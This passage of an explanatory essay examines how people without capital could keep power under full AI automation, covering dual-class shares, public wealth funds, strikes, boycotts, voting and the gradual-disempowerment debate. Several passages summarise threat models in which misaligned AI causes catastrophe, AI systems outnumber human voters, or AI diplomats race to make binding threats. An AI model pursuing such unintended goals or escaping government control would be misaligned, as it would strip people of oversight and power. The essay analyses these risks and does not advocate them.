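| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | At most 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

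According to the filing, owners of Class A shares will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up about 10% of the company by the filing's figures. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the vote.

The founders' power has limits. If no majority of them agrees, their single share votes the same way as the public's shares. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has no end date, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule it if employees side with them.

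Anthropic's structure is unusually complex, but unequal voting rights are now common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Shareholders without control can still sell their shares and spend the money, so broad ownership can support mass consumer demand even if a few people run the companies. But ownership without control gives the public little say over what those companies do. For example, if a public fund bought every Class A share in Anthropic, the founders could still outvote it.

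### Public funds and private shares

Reich wants a public fund to own half of all AI shares and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska already does something similar with oil money. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of mineral royalties goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

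The Alaska Permanent Fund has paid almost every Alaskan, including children, a dividend every year since 1982. The state constitution does not protect these payments. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The state now also uses the fund's earnings to pay for public services, which leaves less for dividends. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices had more than tripled since then.

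Alaska's record is good evidence that a public fund can last for decades, but not that it can replace wages. Residents also do not own the fund as shareholders own a company, because they cannot sell their part of it, leave it to their children, or keep receiving dividends if they move away.

Alaska now draws about 5% of the value of its Permanent Fund each year. If a fund did this in an economy where the return on capital equalled the growth rate, its share of total wealth would halve every 14 years, though its payments might still grow quickly.

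A fund large enough to replace wages would have to choose between supporting demand and keeping its share of the capital. In the running example, a fund that owned 58% of the capital would receive 55 of the 95 in profits. Paying out all 55 would bring everyone else's income back to 60. Private owners would consume 15 and invest 25, so firms would sell their full output. But private owners would own all the new capital, so if the economy started with 300 units of capital that never wore out, the fund's share would fall from 58% to 53% in one year.

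To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest 62.5% of its income, the same fraction as private owners. That would leave about 21 to pay out. Total investment would then have to rise from 25 to 59 to keep the factories busy.

An alternative to a basic income is to give people shares of their own. In Patel's June conversation, Imas worries that a basic income would leave people dependent on whoever was in power, and argues that property rights in capital would be safer. Trammell suggests that the government could buy shares for everyone with money from a broad tax, perhaps on consumption. He prefers this to seizing part of one famous company.

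Choosing the shares would be difficult, because today's leading AI company might fail and a robotics firm might take over its business. Imas thinks the choice would matter less if AI turns out like electricity, whose gains went mostly to the firms and households that used it. An index fund would then capture much of the benefit. But if a few AI companies keep most of the profit, as social media platforms have, people will need shares in the right ones.

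People can also sell their shares. Some Kuwaitis sold their government-issued rights to buy shares, and many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers for very little in the early 1990s. Without wages, someone who sold could not buy back in. Trammell and Patel suggest that the government might have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital. A public fund limits this automatically, but then politicians decide how much to pay out.

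Countries with little capital would face the same problem as families with none. Poor countries have often grown quickly by importing equipment and making their workers more productive, but this would no longer help if machines did all the work. Trammell thinks these countries should start buying stakes in AI supply chains now, through public funds or subsidies for citizens who buy shares.

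## What power people without capital would keep

People who own no shares can still influence an economy by withholding something others need, voting for a different government, or causing disruption. A threat to do any of these is credible if people can withstand the consequences of carrying it out, if enough of them act together, and if the other side cannot easily replace what it would lose.

| Source of influence | How people use it | What makes the threat credible |
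|---|---|---|
| Labour | Strike, resign or work slowly | The employer cannot quickly replace them, and strikers have savings or union pay |
| Custom as buyers | Boycott a firm | Buyers have an alternative, and many of them join in |
| Taxes paid | Evade tax, emigrate, or demand something in return for paying | The state has no other large source of money |
| Votes | Replace the government | Officials count honestly, losers leave office, and winners can enforce their decisions |
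| Force and disruption | Riot, block roads, revolt, or refuse orders as soldiers | The police and army cannot or will not stop it |
| Ownership | Vote shares, sell them, or refuse to invest | Courts uphold property rights, and the shares carry votes |

Full automation would remove the first of these, because nobody would need the work that a striker withholds. It would also remove most of the third, because people without wages would have little for the state to tax except money it had given them.

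### Strikes and boycotts

Strikes in the United States had lost much of their force before modern AI. *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2024) estimates that strikers gained 5–10% in wages before the 1980s and nothing afterwards. The number of workers on strike fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000. *Desperate measures* (Rosenfeld), which used records of nearly every authorised stoppage from 1984 to 2002, also found that strikes no longer raised pay, even where unions were still relatively strong.

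Teachers have done better. Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg (2024), in *The Effects of Teacher Strikes on Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity*, studied 745 American teacher strikes between 2007 and 2024. Five years after the average strike, annual pay and benefits were 6% higher, a gain of $7,629, and there were 3% fewer pupils per teacher. A school district can't move abroad, and teachers' strength comes partly from the votes of parents who need the schools open. When teachers in West Virginia went on strike in 2018, thousands of parents and neighbours protested with them, and the state agreed to a 5% raise.

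Boycotts have a fair record too, at least when they make the news. King (2008) studied boycotts of American corporations that newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 targeted firms, 53 gave in, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Boycotts that went unreported probably did worse.

Firms rarely gave in to boycotts because of lost sales. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King explains that many people who denounce a company keep buying from it out of habit, and others were never its customers, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC. Firms mostly wanted to protect their reputations. The Kellogg School of Management reports that in another of King's studies, a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the boycott's announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national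 coverage if the boycott continued.

Boycotts can sometimes cut sales a great deal. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?* describes a study by Chavis and Leslie, who used supermarket scanner data to measure the American boycott of French wine in 2003. They found that sales fell by 26% at the boycott's peak and by 13% on average over six months. The boycotters were protesting against France's opposition to the Iraq war, and France did not change its position.

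Boycotts stay small partly because people free-ride. Suppose each of a million customers would lose $50 by giving up a product and gain $200 if the boycott succeeded. If they all join and succeed, each gains $150 overall. But a single customer who joins loses $50 and hardly affects the result, so each is tempted to keep buying and let the others boycott. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* cites experiments in which 40–60% of people were willing to punish unfriendly behaviour even when doing so left them worse off, which may be why boycotts happen at all. Strikers face the same temptation, but a union can pay them while they are out, and everyone can see who crosses the picket line.

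The studies measure different things, so they cannot show whether strikes or boycotts work better. They suggest that strikes win money from employers who cannot replace their workers, while boycotts mostly embarrass well-known companies into changing their conduct. Embarrassment would still work under full automation on a company that cared about its public image, but it might not work on one that sold robots to mines.

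### Customers with the seller's money

Withholding spending gives buyers even less power when their money comes from the sellers. In the running example, a tax on owners can fund payments of 55, which bring everyone else's income to 60 and leave owners with profits of 40. If people protest by refusing to spend 6 of their 60, profits fall to 34. But if the government then cuts the payments by 6 and people spend everything they still receive, profits return to 40 and everyone else has about 6 less to live on.

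Sellers also pay wages, but they lose their workers' labor if they stop. A government that stops paying a basic income loses only the recipients' spending, which the basic income itself had funded.

People who live on transfers could still choose between firms. If they moved some of their spending from one supermarket chain to another, the first chain would lose those sales, and cutting everyone's payments would not bring them back. Transfers would therefore preserve consumers' power over individual firms but give them very little power over owners as a group or over the government that sets the payments.

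So even if owners needed mass demand, as Reich believes, ordinary people might gain little power from that need. Owners would need somebody to spend the money, but this would not give any particular person a claim to it. A government could attach conditions to the money, much as Ford's inspectors decided which workers deserved their five dollars.

### Votes and force

Voting is probably the best hope for people without capital, because it does not depend on having an income. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI systems control much of the economy. That power depends on who else can vote. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots join the workforce as legal persons, become the main producers and consumers, and eventually outnumber human voters.

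Voters still shape AI politics in the United States. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Most voters lived in households that earned wages, so the elections are weak evidence of what would happen if voting were the only power people had left.

Force has traditionally been the last resort of people without votes. It works partly because police and soldiers are people, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build an army and police force of completely loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings. Sabotage might remain possible for longer, because it is hard to guard every power line and mine. But the damage would also hurt people who relied on the same power lines for heat and food.

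### Who would depend on whom

The table compares five ways of replacing mass consumer demand funded by wages. It assumes full automation and describes the influence of people who own no capital.

| Arrangement | Who decides what gets made | Whom they depend on | What influence other people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass demand funded by transfers | Recipients choose products, but the government sets their budget | Owners who pay the tax, and voters if elections are fair | Votes, and choice between firms |
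| Production for wealthy owners | Owners, through what they buy | Courts and security forces that protect their property | Votes, if the government can tax owners, and some labour if owners want human services |
| State direction | Rulers or elected officials | Whoever controls the machines and security forces, and voters in a democracy | Votes in a democracy, otherwise mainly disruption |
| Resource-style rents | The state and the companies that export | Foreign customers and suppliers | Votes where democracy was secure beforehand, otherwise the threat of revolt |
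| Trade among AI systems | AI systems, or the people who set their goals | Suppliers of power and chips, and governments that enforce contracts | Votes, while governments can still control the machines |

Transfers give people the most say over products, but their income would still depend on politics. In every row, the power votes give people depends on whether an elected government can make owners, companies and AI systems obey it.

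### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence in all these ways without any AI system seizing power. The paper distinguishes two kinds of influence. People use the first deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. The second comes from being needed. Firms, governments and even ideologies have always relied on people, so none could neglect or harm them too badly for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind has done more to protect people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

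Competition would then remove people from one job after another. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. A government would automate its offices and police because rival states did. Harmful ideologies used to die out when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading these ideologies.

Losing power in one area would also cause people to lose it in others. Companies could spend their profits on lobbying. If governments replaced lost wages with transfers, people would come to rely on the state just as it stopped needing their taxes, and the state would gain economic leverage over them.

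Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson gives what is probably the strongest reply. He argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the capital, and capable AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax those heavily. Income would therefore still go to humans, though only to a small number of them.

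Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control, unless their AI systems were misaligned, pursuing goals nobody intended. These leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and only a few rivals to make deals with. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Because any loss of power would be gradual, people could also study it as it happened and respond.

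One of Kulveit's co-authors disagrees about the deals. In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they imagine several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or each might rush to make binding threats before the others could. The co-author isn't certain which is more likely, and there is no obvious way to find out in advance.

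Formal control can also become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. The history behind this is more reassuring, because British kings noticed they were losing power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to remove much of it.

Davidson's reply offers little reassurance to people without capital. He accepts that states could lose their reason to serve citizens once citizens' work has no value, and that power could pass to a few owners, executives and officials. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether those few would lose control too.

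A commenter on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if people were starving while the economy served AI systems, a politician could presumably win an election by promising to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems for advice on what laws to pass, and even on what the law is. That would make many abuses hard for voters to spot, but they would still notice hunger. The objection seems strong as long as elections can change the government and the government can control the machines.

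### Money without talent

Rudolf Laine raises a similar worry for a different reason in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which preceded *The Intelligence Curse*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace nearly all human work.) Laine argues that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Investors often cannot identify the best people, cannot copy the ones they find, and cannot always persuade them to give up their own projects. Laine's example is Bezos's Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX but has fallen far behind it.

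AI would let people who started with money buy results directly, because anyone with enough computers could run thousands of copies of the best AI scientist and tell them what to work on. People who started without money would lose their usual ways of rising, such as founding a company or making a discovery. Laine expects politics to change least, because voters will probably still want human politicians.

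Laine assumes that governments might well pay a basic income, so poverty is not the main concern. In Laine's best case, society would resemble a much richer and more unequal Norway in which no outsider could ever challenge the ruling group. Laine doubts that governments would choose to equalize wealth, because large falls in inequality have almost always come from war, revolution, state collapse or disease.

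Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that voters may become less tolerant of great fortunes. Voters accept these fortunes now partly because the economy needs entrepreneurs, and would have less reason to if the rich were unemployed too and might live forever. They could tax fortunes enough to make them grow more slowly than the economy, which Alexander considers "pretty likely".

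Alexander also thinks people could build capital from a basic income. Someone who invested half of a $50,000 payment at a thousandfold return would have $25 million a year later. That return is far higher than Binder's estimates suggest. If investments doubled once a year, reaching the same sum would take ten years, and existing fortunes would also have grown a thousandfold. Recipients who saved would therefore become richer than those who didn't, but they would not catch up with the existing owners.

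The argument about taxes is better, but it assumes that voters would still control a government stronger than the owners, which Laine doubts. Alexander suggests one way to make this more likely: checking whether AI companies instruct their systems to side with the company or with the government when the two conflict. Systems that sided with the government would help voters in a democracy. But by Laine's figures, only about 13% of the world's people live in a liberal democracy, and obedient systems would also help a leader who wanted to stay in office illegally.

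### When generosity is cheap

A very rich economy could keep everybody comfortable with a tiny share of its output. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculates that if the economy grew 100-fold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people as well off as they are now. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans currently redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects the world to redistribute enough.

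A single donor might be enough to provide for people without capital. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander jokes that if a few people ended up owning galaxies, the worst case for everyone else would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before the gifts came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take 16 years in an economy that doubled every year.

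These sums are correct at today's prices. But if competition for land and energy made food ten times as expensive relative to other goods, a family that now spends a tenth of its income on food would need its entire share of that 1% just to eat as well as before. A government could prevent this by reserving farmland and energy for people, which would again require it to overrule richer bidders. Alexander also warns that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad few years before the economy grows rich enough for small gifts to support them.

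People don't always give, even when giving would cost them little. Even before its cuts in 2025, the US government spent only about a quarter of 1% of national income on foreign aid, though a little more money would have made a large difference to very poor people. It redistributes about a hundred times as much at home. Americans may care more about one another than about foreigners, but it probably also matters that recipients at home can vote.

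Alexander treats rule by a few very rich people as a serious threat to democracy and freedom, and does not claim that abundance would solve the problem of power. A person could live comfortably on Amodei's moon and still have no say in governing the galaxy.

### Whether democracy needs useful citizens

If votes are the best protection for people without capital, it matters why they have votes. In *Is Democracy a Fad*, Ben Garfinkel notes that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and that democracy became common only in the last two centuries. In a leading explanation of this change, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that industrialisation made elites less afraid of democracy and more afraid of refusing it.

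In a farming society, the poor can seize an aristocrat's land and divide it among themselves. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one somewhere else. Factory owners also gain from public schools, because they need educated workers. But industry also brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and states came to depend on mass armies of ordinary men. Long supply chains made strikes and unrest more disruptive.

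Garfinkel argues that automation would reverse most of this. Elites would not need workers or soldiers, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large population living on welfare might demand a much bigger share of the wealth, and shares in robot factories are easy to redistribute. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, but admits that the theory doesn't explain many historical cases and leaves out culture.

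Several rights have outlasted the usefulness that helped people win them. In 1971, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so its government does not need citizens as soldiers, yet it has held regular elections since 1953. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but they keep the vote and often receive large pensions.

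None of these groups suddenly became useless in a society where everyone else was useless too. Eighteen-year-olds still work and pay taxes, and so do most Costa Ricans. Pensioners have working children, and workers who vote for pensions expect to receive their own. These cases are good evidence that elites do not take away rights as soon as the original reason for them is gone, but poor evidence about a society in which hardly anyone does work that others need.

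Other cases are less encouraging. Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tens of thousands of tenants, in many places because sheep brought in more money. Almost none of the tenants could vote. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief generally lost the right to vote, under laws passed by a parliament that other citizens had elected. Voters would be less likely to support such a law if most of them lived on transfers, but a government that no longer feared them might still pass one.

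People without capital seem more likely to keep the rights they already have than to win new ones, which fits the evidence that oil income does less harm to countries that are already democratic. This is a reason to act early. *Position* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI use before they lose their reasons to care about citizens, and Laine wants people to secure good treatment while they still have leverage. A later government could repeal such laws, but it would have to take away something people already had.
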